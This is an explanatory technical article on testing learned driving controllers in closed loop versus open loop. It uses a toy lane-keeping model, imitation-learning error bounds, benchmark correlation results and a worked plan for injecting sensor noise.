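# Testing learned controllers in closed loop with noisy inputs, and why non-smooth control matters for safety

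## Learned controllers, feedback and the two kinds of test

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to control commands. In a car, it may map camera images and the current speed to a steering angle and an acceleration. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces this decades-old idea back to ALVINN, a small network by Dean Pomerleau that predicted the steering-wheel angle from camera and radar images and kept a car in its lane on public roads. Many newer driving networks instead output a short planned path, which a conventional controller turns into steering and pedal commands. In both designs, the output moves the vehicle, which changes what the sensors pick up next.

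### The control loop

A controlled system's state is the set of numbers, such as position, heading and speed, that together with the commands determine how it moves next. At each time step, a sensor measures the state, usually only in part and never quite exactly, and the controller computes a command from that reading. Motors or brakes carry out the command, the system moves to its next state, and the sensor measures the new state.

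Engineers call this cycle feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site to a textbook by Åström and Murray, defines feedback as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. The system is "closed loop" when the connections form a cycle and "open loop" when something breaks the cycle. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) uses the common example of cruise control. A closed-loop cruise control compares the car's actual speed with the desired speed and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. An open-loop one sets the throttle according to a plan made in advance, so it doesn't correct for a hill that slows the car down.

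A much simpler system is enough to show most of what matters. Take a vehicle that travels along a straight lane and can only correct its sideways position:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the lateral offset from the lane centre at step t, in metres, and u(t) is the lateral speed that the controller commands, in metres per second. Each step lasts 0.1 s, so a command of 1 m/s shifts the vehicle by 0.1 m. The last term, w(t), is a random sideways push, such as one from a gust of wind. It takes a new value at every step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 m. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures the typical distance from the mean in the same units as the values.

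An expert driver of this vehicle follows the rule u = −2x. When the vehicle is half a metre to the left of the centre (x = 0.5), the expert commands 1 m/s to the right. Putting the rule into the equation gives x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), so every step removes a fifth of the offset and adds a new push. The two effects balance when the variance v of the offset (the standard deviation squared) satisfies v = 0.64v + 0.0001. The standard deviation is then about 0.017 m, so in ordinary driving the expert stays within a few centimetres of the centre.

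The factor 2 is the expert's gain, which is how strongly the command responds to a change in the reading. A gain of 10 would remove the whole offset in one step. Above 20, each correction would overshoot the centre by more than the original offset, and the vehicle would swing wider and wider, which is the instability that FBSwiki lists among the drawbacks of feedback. The expert's rule is a simple example of proportional control. A known weakness of this kind of control is that it pushes back against an error without necessarily driving it to zero. If a steady crosswind pushed the vehicle 0.01 m to the left at every step, the vehicle would settle 0.05 m left of centre, where the command of −0.1 m/s just cancels the wind.

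### Two ways to train a controller

Most learned driving controllers start from imitation learning. Somebody records an expert at work, and the recording yields pairs of an observation o and the expert's action y. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ until its outputs match the expert's as closely as possible. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write this as minimising the average loss

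(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

over the N recorded pairs, where π_θ is the policy and L measures the mismatch between its output and the expert's. For the lane vehicle, suppose that the policy has the form u = −kx, with k the only parameter, and that L is the squared error. The average loss is then (2 − k)² times the average of x² in the recording, and training ends at k = 2. A real network has millions of parameters and camera images in place of x, but the principle is the same. The expert need not be a person either: an optimisation program that knows the exact state of a simulated car can supply the actions.

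In reinforcement learning, the learner learns from a reward instead of an expert's actions. The designer writes the reward, a number that scores each step, and the learner acts in an environment and changes its parameters to raise the expected total. Yang and colleagues give that total as R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Tampuu and colleagues report that driving rewards commonly favour speed along the road and penalise crashes. They add that reinforcement learning needs more data than imitation and is hard to apply to real cars, since the learner has to try things out. Much of this training therefore takes place in simulators.

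The choice of reward directly shapes the controller. If the lane vehicle receives a reward of −x² at each step and its readings are exact, the best gain is 10, compared with the expert's 2, because nothing in that reward penalizes violent commands. Adding a penalty on u² lowers the best gain. Many developers now train a first policy by imitation and then refine it with rewards or other feedback. Yang and colleagues survey this refinement stage, which they call "post-training".

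### One controller, two tests

Open-loop evaluation scores a controller's outputs on recorded inputs, without letting them affect what comes next. Closed-loop evaluation lets the outputs drive the real or simulated system, so that they determine the later inputs. (The terms are borrowed from control engineering with a shift of meaning. In an open-loop test the controller may well be one designed for feedback; it is the tester who has cut the loop.)

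Suppose training on the lane vehicle stopped too early and left a policy u = −1.5x. For simplicity, assume the random push w is zero and the vehicle starts at x = 0.5. In the open-loop test, the tester feeds the policy each offset recorded during the expert's drive and compares the policy's command with the expert's. In the closed-loop test, the policy controls the vehicle from the same starting point.

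| Time (s) | Recorded offset (m) | Expert's command (m/s) | Policy's command, open loop (m/s) | Offset with policy in charge (m) | Policy's command, closed loop (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.500 | −1.000 | −0.750 | 0.500 | −0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | −0.800 | −0.600 | 0.425 | −0.638 |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | −0.640 | −0.480 | 0.361 | −0.542 |
| 0.3 | 0.256 | −0.512 | −0.384 | 0.307 | −0.461 |

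The two tests give the same values only in the first row. In the open-loop test, the offset at 0.1 s is 0.400 m regardless of the policy's previous command, because that is where the expert's vehicle was. In the closed-loop test, it is 0.425 m because the policy's weaker command moved the vehicle less.

The two tests also produce different kinds of score. The open-loop test measures the error between commands, here a mean absolute error of about 0.18 m/s over the four steps. The closed-loop test measures how the vehicle drove, and here the vehicle was still 0.307 m off centre after 0.3 s. For real driving tasks, Tampuu and colleagues list closed-loop measures such as the percentage of successful trials, the number of collisions and other infractions, and the average distance between infractions. They also point out that researchers do not use open-loop tests for controllers trained by reinforcement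 learning, which may drive safely without driving like the person in the recording.

With the random push included again, the two kinds of test also differ in repeatability. A recording contains the pushes that happened on that one drive, so a deterministic policy gets the same open-loop score every time. A run, or rollout, is one closed-loop test from a starting state to a fixed end. Each run can draw new pushes, so results vary between runs and a single run is only one sample of the possible results.

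For a camera-based controller the closed-loop test needs a simulator that can produce images. Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024), in *ABNet*, a paper on neural controllers with built-in safety constraints, tested driving policies in VISTA, a simulator that generates scenes from real driving data. At each time step VISTA supplied a front-view image, the network computed a steering and an acceleration command from it, and the commands moved the virtual car, which determined the next image. The cycle repeated until the final time, and the team made 100 such runs. (The peer-reviewed version by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) has a different subtitle and one more author.)

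*Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a popular driving benchmark, holds that closed-loop evaluation is more faithful than open-loop evaluation and that safety confines it to simulation. Simulation is the normal setting, but the second claim is a little too strong, since Tampuu and colleagues cite several groups that let their networks steer real vehicles. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the two kinds of test can disagree because an open-loop test scores a policy in the expert's states, while a closed-loop test scores it in the states its own commands produce.

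Some published protocols combine features of open-loop and closed-loop tests, and their names don't reliably show which kind they are. A test is closed-loop, in the sense used here, if the controller's next input depends on its last command. In the first version of NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, the policy plans once from recorded observations, and a simulation runs the plan for a few seconds without giving the policy new observations. Yang and colleagues class this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based scores, which seems right. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other road users repeat recorded trajectories and do not react, but a simulator generates the tested vehicle's observations as it moves, so the test is closed-loop with unresponsive traffic.

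### Noise, disturbances and the quantities to measure

Errors can enter the loop at two places. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019) separates load disturbances, which drive the system away from its desired state, from measurement noise, which corrupts information about the system's state. The push w(t) is a load disturbance because it moves the vehicle. Input noise n(t) is added to the controller's reading and leaves the true state unchanged. The lane vehicle's controller therefore reads x(t) + n(t), and the expert's rule gives u(t) = −2(x(t) + n(t)).

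Suppose the vehicle is exactly at the lane centre. If a gust moves it 0.05 m to the left, the reading is 0.05 and the expert commands −0.1 m/s, which is the right thing to do. If instead the vehicle stays put and the sensor is wrong by 0.05 m, the reading is again 0.05 and the command is again −0.1 m/s, but now the command pushes a perfectly placed vehicle 0.01 m off centre. From that one reading no controller can tell the two cases apart. The noise did not touch the vehicle directly; it got there through the command. With noisy readings the whole loop becomes

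x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.2n(t) + w(t)

and the middle term exists only because the loop is closed. In an open-loop test the same noise would alter the command being scored and go no further.

A run's control profile is the sequence of commands the controller issues during that run, plotted against time. Control is non-smooth when the profile has large or rapid changes from one time step to the next. Jitter is the amount of such change within a single run.

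Control uncertainty is the standard deviation of a command at a given time across repeated runs. For example, with 100 runs, the control uncertainty at two seconds is the standard deviation of the 100 commands issued at that time. Despite its name, it does not measure a network's confidence in its own output.

Jitter and control uncertainty can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because input noise tends to raise both. A controller that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 m/s at every step, in the same order in every run, has large jitter, with a change of 0.2 m/s at each step, but zero control uncertainty. A controller that commands a constant +0.1 m/s in half of the runs and a constant −0.1 m/s in the other half has no jitter, but its control uncertainty is 0.1 m/s at every moment.

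None of these quantities measures danger, so a tester also needs a safety margin b(x), a function of the state that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. A natural choice is the distance to an obstacle, which for a circle of radius R is the distance from the vehicle to the circle's centre minus R. Xiao and colleagues instead use the squared distance to the centre minus R², which has the same sign everywhere but can't be read as clearance in metres. At 5 m from the centre of an obstacle with a 3 m radius, the plain margin is 2 m and the squared version is 16 m². At 3.1 m, the two are 0.1 m and 0.61 m².

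The margin is computed from the true state, not the sensor reading, and the true state is available in a simulator. If a wall runs along the lane vehicle's left side at x = 1 and we treat the vehicle as a point, the margin is b(x) = 1 − x. A vehicle at x = 1.02 has hit the wall and has a margin of −0.02 m, even if its sensor reports 0.98.

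## Why a small prediction error does not show that a controller works

Because an open-loop test covers only the expert's states, its score contains no information about how a learned controller behaves anywhere else.

Suppose a network copies the lane vehicle's expert perfectly when the offset is below 0.05 m, but commands zero at larger offsets. That threshold is three standard deviations of the expert's own driving, so the recording contains almost no examples beyond it. On a new recording of the expert, the network's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 0.006 m/s. If a strong gust then carried the vehicle to x = 0.5, the expert would halve that offset in about three steps. The network would command zero, so random pushes would move the vehicle back and forth until it either returned below 0.05 m or hit the wall at x = 1. It would have about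 a 47% chance of hitting the wall first.

Tampuu and colleagues describe the same problem for real cars and call it distribution shift. An expert who always drives near the middle of the road provides no examples of how to get back there. If the controller's errors in unfamiliar states carry the car even further from familiar ones, they lead to more errors. Researchers call this compounding error.

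*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 269 junction turns in three simulators built from recordings of real drives. For one model, garage, it measured how often the point two seconds ahead on the planned path left a 1 m corridor around the human driver's path. This happened on 2–3% of the frames inside a junction when the car was at positions the human had reached, and on 12% when garage drove on from its own states.

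They also rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry, which made garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed, and a model named WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44, though only when the rotation pointed to one side. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused 1 failure in 176 runs. The team then took 10 turns that garage had failed and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error. Garage completed 7 of them with this correction, and none when the same rotation had a random sign. The counts are small, but the random-sign control makes explanations other than uncorrected heading errors unlikely. Small errors also accumulate on straight roads, but most of the models steer back there.

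### Equal errors, different outcomes

Distribution shift is only half of the trouble. Two controllers can have the same error in every state and still drive completely differently.

The controller u = 0 never steers, and u = −4x steers twice as hard as the expert's u = −2x. At any offset x, each command differs from the expert's by 2|x|. The expert's offsets have a standard deviation of 0.0167 m, so both controllers have a root-mean-square open-loop error of 0.033 m/s.

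In closed loop, u = 0 turns the vehicle's equation into x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t). Nothing removes the pushes, so their variances add up, and after 400 steps (40 seconds) the standard deviation of the offset is 0.01 × √400 = 0.2 m. With u = −4x the equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + w(t), and the variance settles where v = 0.36v + 0.0001, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0125 m, smaller than the expert's.

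A third controller follows the expert's rule but always steers 0.033 m/s too far to the left, so its open-loop error is also 0.033 m/s.

| Controller | Open-loop error (m/s) | Typical distance from centre after 400 steps (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, u = −2x | 0 | 0.017 |
| No steering, u = 0 | 0.033 | 0.200 |
| Strong steering, u = −4x | 0.033 | 0.0125 |
| Biased, u = −2x + 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.024 |

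All distances are root-mean-square values for a vehicle that starts at the centre. The biased controller settles about 0.017 m to the left, just as the expert settles off centre in a steady crosswind. The vehicle without steering keeps drifting. After 10,000 steps, or roughly 17 minutes, the standard deviation of its position is 1 m, and nearly a third of the runs would already have hit the wall.

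The controller u = 0 steers too little and u = −4x steers too much, but squaring the error or taking its absolute value discards its direction. More varied recordings wouldn't help distinguish them, since the two errors are equal in size at every offset. The errors differ in size only after the loop closes. After 400 steps, the vehicle without steering is in states where its command differs from the expert's by 0.4 m/s, twelve times its open-loop error, while the error of u = −4x has shrunk to 0.025 m/s.

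The ranking is based on exact sensor readings. A gain of 4 passes twice as much sensor noise into the command as a gain of 2, so noise can remove the strong controller's advantage.

### How fast errors can grow

How bad can it get? Ross and Bagnell gave a widely used answer in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let each of the T steps in a run have a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the controller π chooses a different action from the expert π*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

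J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The probability that the controller makes at least one mistake during the run is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be in states where its behavior is unknown, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 400, the extra cost could be as high as 160 out of a possible 400, and doubling the length of the run quadruples the bound.

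This is an upper bound, and a controller that recovers from its mistakes will stay far below it. But in some problems the total loss does grow with T². Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. A program with an error rate of 0.001 makes 0.4 mistakes on average in 400 steps if it is given the correct previous item each time. If it is given its own previous output instead, it makes about 62 by their formula, because one mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake happens to correct the sequence.

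Ross and colleagues then showed how to get growth proportional to T. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with ordinary imitation. The trained policy then drives, the expert labels the states that the policy reached with the action it would have taken there, and these new pairs join the training data. Training and driving alternate in this way for many rounds. The policy therefore learns from its own states, and its error ε in those states is what enters the bound:

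J(π) ≤ J(π*) + cTε

plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here c is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the lane vehicle c is small. A wrong command that shifts the vehicle by some distance leads, under the expert, to offsets of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on times that distance, which sum to 5 times the shift. With c = 5, ε = 0.001 and T = 400, the extra cost is 2 instead of 160.

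This improvement depends on several assumptions. An expert must be available to label any state the policy reaches, including states no sensible driver would get into. The number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to cT, and the simplest form of the theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. Some policy of the chosen type must also be able to imitate the expert well across all the collected states, or ε stays large. Finally, the expert must be able to recover from the policy's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of a run, such as driving off a cliff, c can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

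Gao and colleagues tried DAgger on an open-source lane-keeping model that could hardly turn at junctions. On one simulator, training on recorded drives raised its pass rate from 19% to 51%, and DAgger training in closed loop then raised it to 76%. Leaving out the samples from the policy's own states lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators, so those samples account for only part of the gain.

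#### Continuous commands

Ross and Bagnell's bound is nearly useless for real-valued actions such as steering angles and speeds. Its ε is the rate at which the learner's action differs at all from the expert's, and a network almost never outputs exactly the expert's number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner with n exact samples of a function with limited slope can get within about 1/n of it on average, but the expected rate of any disagreement remains 1. With ε = 1, the bound is T², although the total cost cannot exceed T.

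Their main result is a lower bound, and it is much worse than quadratic. They construct a set of control problems in which imitation looks easy: with n demonstrations, a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to the order of εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. For any learning method that returns a "simple" controller, at least one problem in the set then has a closed-loop error, in expected extra cost, of at least a constant times

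min{1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

where L limits how steeply the controller's command changes with the state and M limits how sharply that slope changes. The factor 1.05ᵀ doubles about every 14 steps and passes 130 after 100 steps. The second term is a cap, so the guaranteed error stops growing at some point. (The number 1.05 comes from the construction and is no forecast for any particular car.)

The result is surprising because the systems in it return to rest both when left alone and under the expert. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Whatever simple controller the learner returns destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors there grow exponentially. In a simulation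 of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that zero commands and even random commands started out worse than the learned controllers but ended up better, because their errors did not accumulate. For the lane vehicle, by contrast, doing nothing was the bad choice. Without knowing the system, one cannot tell from an open-loop score which of these cases applies.

The theorem applies only when the learner does not know how the system responds to commands, gets no further contact with the system or the expert after the demonstrations, and produces a "simple" controller. A simple controller is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same randomness, if any, in every state. A controller that breaks one of these three conditions can avoid the failure in the proof's worst-case example. For instance, action chunking, or committing to several commands at a time, gives the controller a form of memory.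 But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

They also prove that plain imitation is safe if the system under the learned controller is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. The closed-loop error is then at most a fixed multiple of the open-loop error, however long the run. For u = −4x, without the random pushes, to match their setting, the multiple is 15. For u = 0 there is no such multiple, because a displaced vehicle never returns. Imitation is also safe if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around its usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding noise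 to the expert's commands during recording can provide this coverage without querying the expert again later. Tampuu and colleagues caution that such noise may be too dangerous outside a simulator.

### What the driving benchmarks show

Researchers have scored the same models in both open and closed loop to test how well open-loop scores predict driving in practice, which these theorems don't establish.

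For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks differed in the amount and kind of training data, in depth and in training method. At several points during training, the team measured each network's squared steering error on recorded drives and its success rate over 25 navigation trials. Among the better half of the models, in a town and weather absent from the training data, the correlation between the two measures had a size of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trials.

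The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives with noise in the expert's commands, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras that faced 30° to the left and right. Both changes add views from states off the expert's path, which the theory suggests should help. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error also raised the correlation, to 0.61. Comparisons between individual networks are less reliable. In the unfamiliar town, balancing the training data raised the success rate from 0.36 to 0.56 with almost no change in squared error, but the difference is only between 9 and 14 successes out of 25, which could be due to chance.

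The nuPlan benchmark, which has 1,300 hours of recorded driving, supports both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that a good score in one did not imply a good score in the other. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every learned planner they tested in closed loop, and a hybrid of rules and learning won that year's nuPlan challenge.

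#### A stronger open-loop score

These results are old for this field, and a more recent question is whether a better open-loop metric can predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results instead of running models. It measures closed-loop performance with the driving score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle.

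For the traditional open-loop measure, the distance between the planned and the recorded path, they had seven methods. They report a rank correlation with the driving score of −0.36, which would mean a weak tendency for lower error to go with better driving. Their own table doesn't give that number. The squared differences in rank add up to 64, so the correlation is

1 − (6 × 64)/(7 × 48) = −0.14

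The conclusion that there is no reliable link still holds, and if anything is stronger. But seven methods are too few to show that there is no link at all. Removing just the method with by far the largest error changes the correlation from −0.14 to +0.37.

The newer measure is NAVSIM's PDM score. It simulates the planned path for four seconds and computes

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC measures whether the vehicle avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A bad enough violation of either brings the whole score to zero. The other terms are time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the driving score across eight methods, which their table confirms.

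That is a large improvement on displacement error, though with only eight methods, a rough 95% interval for the correlation still runs from about 0.55 to 0.98. The two correlations are also not fully comparable, because they use different sets of methods and different versions of the driving score. The PDM score correctly ranks the three methods that appear in both sets, while displacement error ranks them in exactly the reverse order. This also favors the PDM score, but it is based on only three methods.

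A planner called SafeDrive ranks third of the eight on the PDM score but fifth in closed loop, even though it has the highest marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, which has little effect on the PDM score over four seconds but leads to penalties for slow driving and running out of time on a whole route. Progress alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance, on which the eight methods hardly differed.

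Gao and colleagues give a reason not to rely too heavily on the 0.90. They looked only at turns, for the four released models that had a NAVSIM score. In NAVSIM, 86–95% of these models' plans succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, the models passed between 9% and 68% of the turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator. A score can therefore rank models fairly well and still greatly overstate how well any of them drives. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) gives a smaller example, where one model made 100% of the required progress at two junctions in open loop but 76% and 45% in closed loop.

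#### Deciding whether to release an update

This problem arises in practice when a team retrains a planner already in use and has to decide whether to release the new version. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated this with two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They updated each planner on seven groups of driving scenes in sequence, using four training methods and three stream settings (two training seeds with the groups in one order, and one run with the order reversed). The open-loop measure was the average distance between the planned and recorded paths on 5,120 samples. The closed-loop measure was nuPlan's driving score, scaled here from 0 to 1, over 64 simulated 20-second scenarios.

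In 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, the final model had a lower open-loop error than the original. In all 12, it drove worse in closed loop. A team that released updates on the strength of open-loop error would have released six models that had become worse. Some of the results were:

| Model | Open-loop error (m) | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, original | 3.56 | 0.528 |
| PlanTF, all weights retrained, reverse order | 3.37 | 0.364 |
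| PlanTF, small added modules trained with replay of old samples | 3.03 | 0.454 |
| Diffusion Planner, original | 2.98 | 0.823 |
| Diffusion Planner, added modules with replay | 3.84 | 0.828 |
| Diffusion Planner, added modules without replay | 11.17 | 0.318 |

Some gaps in the table are uncertain. For PlanTF with replay, the 95% interval for the change in closed-loop score runs from −0.182 to +0.036, which includes zero. On a larger set of 720 scenarios, all eight final models that Li and colleagues tested scored below their originals, including the Diffusion Planner with replay, which looks unharmed in the table. They present the reversals as proof that such cases exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. In the table's last row, an update wrecked the planner, and both tests showed the damage.

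### What open-loop tests are good for

Open-loop tests are still useful. They are repeatable, need no simulator and take far less computing time than closed-loop tests. Their inputs are sensor recordings made in real light and traffic. In one setting, they can also predict closed-loop performance well.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models of the same design with increasing amounts of computation, turned them into driving policies and counted their failures in closed loop. Closed-loop failures and open-loop errors both fell along a power law as computation grew. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and point out that the studies that found no transfer between the two had compared different models. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports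 that closed-loop performance improves smoothly as the training data grow, though it levels off after about 20,000 scenes for policies trained by imitation.

The lane vehicle shows why these findings and the bad correlations can both be right. Take a series of policies u = −kx that training has brought closer and closer to the expert, with gains of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their open-loop errors are 0.025, 0.017 and 0.008 m/s, and in closed loop their offsets have standard deviations of 0.032, 0.023 and 0.019 m. The order is the same because all three make the same kind of mistake, steering too little, in decreasing amounts. Now add a policy from a different source with a gain of 3. Its open-loop error is 0.017 m/s, the same as for a gain of 1, but its standard deviation is 0.014 m, lower than for any of the others. Models of one design trained in one way are likely to err in similar ways, so the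 size of the error is informative. Between designs the kind of error changes as well. (Similarity isn't a guarantee, as PlanTF's updates started from one model and still misled the open-loop test.)

### What closed-loop tests cost, and where simulators mislead

A closed-loop test of one model in CARLA takes hours, according to Wang and colleagues, and the driving score of the same model varies by about 5 points between random seeds. Several adjacent models in their ranking of eight differ by less than that. *MOVER* (2026) shows that even a careful test can leave a result uncertain. Its planner beat two control versions in all three pairs of runs, over 220 routes each, but by only one to five routes. With three pairs, a two-sided sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so the paper calls the gain "consistent in sign but not statistically resolved". Open-loop scores look more precise, but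 they do not measure how the car drives.

A simulator is also a model of the world, and its errors, including those in how other road users behave, affect the result. *NuPlan* (2021) notes that when simulated traffic only repeats its recorded movements, this causes most interventions. For example, a vehicle may drive into the tested car because that car is no longer where the recorded one was. Traffic that reacts solves this problem, but it may favor some planners over others. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), Karnchanachari and colleagues found that a rule-based planner got the best closed-loop scores on nuPlan, but the simulated traffic followed a similar set of rules. They acknowledge that this may have given the planner an unfair advantage, and it may also have affected other comparisons between rule-based and learned planners in that traffic.

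Driving scores also depend on the scoring rules and the simulated traffic. Wang and colleagues cite a planner that scores 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under another, mainly because the protocols treat slow driving differently. HUGSIM, one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, inserts extra vehicles in most scenarios, and some of them steer towards the tested car. The recorded human drive, which cannot react to these vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. A low HUGSIM score may therefore reflect scripted collisions more than poor performance in ordinary driving.

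The most worrying evidence is that the same model's pass rate can vary widely between simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns in HUGSIM and 9% in another simulator, AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66% in AlpaSim and 28% in a third, Odyssey. The five models whose developers had trained or reported results on one of the simulators passed an average of 64% of the turns there and 36% on the other two. The turns also differ between simulators, so simulator error does not explain all of the variation, but success in one simulator does not show that a controller works in general.

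### When each test is enough

An open-loop test is enough to support a claim about commands on recorded inputs, such as how far a steering command changes when a tester adds noise to a camera image. It can also rule out a model that has collapsed. It can be used to choose between models in one series if someone has run several of them in closed loop and found that their open-loop and closed-loop scores correlate. Even then, a safety-aware score like NAVSIM's is a better choice than displacement error. Guan and colleagues also consider displacement error weak evidence of safe driving when used alone.

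Any claim about how the vehicle behaves needs a closed-loop test. So do comparisons between designs, decisions to release an update, and claims that a controller keeps a safety margin or that input noise affects driving in a certain way. The test has to include repeated runs, and some should start away from the expert's path, where the controllers in this section failed. If the claim goes beyond the simulator, testers should ask for at least a second simulator, with different traffic and images, before anyone puts the controller in a real vehicle.

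## How to set up a closed-loop test with noisy inputs

A tester makes most of the important decisions before the first run. For the lane vehicle under the expert's rule, the whole plan could look like this:

1. The vehicle drives along the straight lane with the wall at x = 1. Half of the runs start at the centre and half at x = 0.5. Each run lasts 400 steps unless the vehicle hits the wall first.
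2. Noise enters the reading of x and nothing else.
3. The noise takes a new, independent value at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Later sets of runs use other kinds and sizes of noise.
4. The controller reads the sensor and issues a command every 0.1 s.
5. The first set of runs has no input noise.
6. Every later set repeats the same starts with the same random pushes.
7. The simulator saves the true offset, the reading and the command at every step.

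### Where the noise enters

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) simulated a cart that balances a pole and disturbed the observations, actions and dynamics. Only the observation disturbances are noise in the controller's inputs. The open benchmark suite *safe-control-gym* (2021) can inject repeatable disturbances into state measurements, actions and inertial properties such as mass.

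Switching on every disturbance at once is a reasonable stress test, since real vehicles face them together, but if a controller fails, nobody can tell whether sensor noise caused the failure. *CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controllers of a simulated 1:43 scale racing car, combines disturbances this way under a single noise level that runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 the car has no disturbances. At level 1 it has 1% measurement noise, 2% disturbances to its motion, a 20 ms steering delay, a drifting sensor bias, crosswind, and errors in its assumed mass and tyre stiffness.

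If the controller uses camera images, the tester must also choose whether to add noise to the pixels or to the position that a perception network extracts from them. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) instead varied the perception noise without changing the dynamics, by giving the controller either depth images or ordinary colour images of the same balancing task.

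The noise also has to affect every input that contains the same quantity. In the robot tasks in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026), the controller receives an object's position twice, once in absolute coordinates and once relative to the gripper. Malili added noise to the absolute position and recomputed the relative position from the noisy value. Otherwise, the controller could have used the clean relative position to avoid the noise.

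### Four kinds of noise

Suppose the lane sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. How far the vehicle strays depends on both the size of the errors and how long each one lasts.

| Error in the reading | Standard deviation of the true offset across runs (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.017 |
| Independent at each step, 0.05 m | 0.024 |
| Correlated in time, 0.05 m | 0.045 |
| Constant within each run, 0.05 m | 0.053 |
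| Scaled to the reading, 5% | 0.017 |

These are values for the expert's rule after the vehicle has settled, and they include the random pushes.

Independent noise has little effect on the vehicle's path. Each step moves the vehicle by only a fifth of the error, and successive errors partly cancel because the next one is as likely to push the vehicle back as to push it further.

A common model for correlated noise is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), n(t+1) = 0.9n(t) + e(t), where e(t) is a new random value at each step. To keep the standard deviation of n(t) at 0.05 m, e(t) needs a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.022 m. The resulting error keeps its sign for roughly a second, long enough for the vehicle to follow it.

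A constant sensor offset shifts the vehicle's final position by the full size of the offset. If the sensor always reads 0.05 m too far to the left, the expert steers until the reading is zero, which leaves the vehicle 0.05 m to the right of the centre. The weaker rule u = −0.5x also steers until the reading is zero, so the vehicle ends up in the same place but takes longer to get there. In an open-loop test, this rule would have looked four times as robust as the expert because it responds only a quarter as strongly to the same error.

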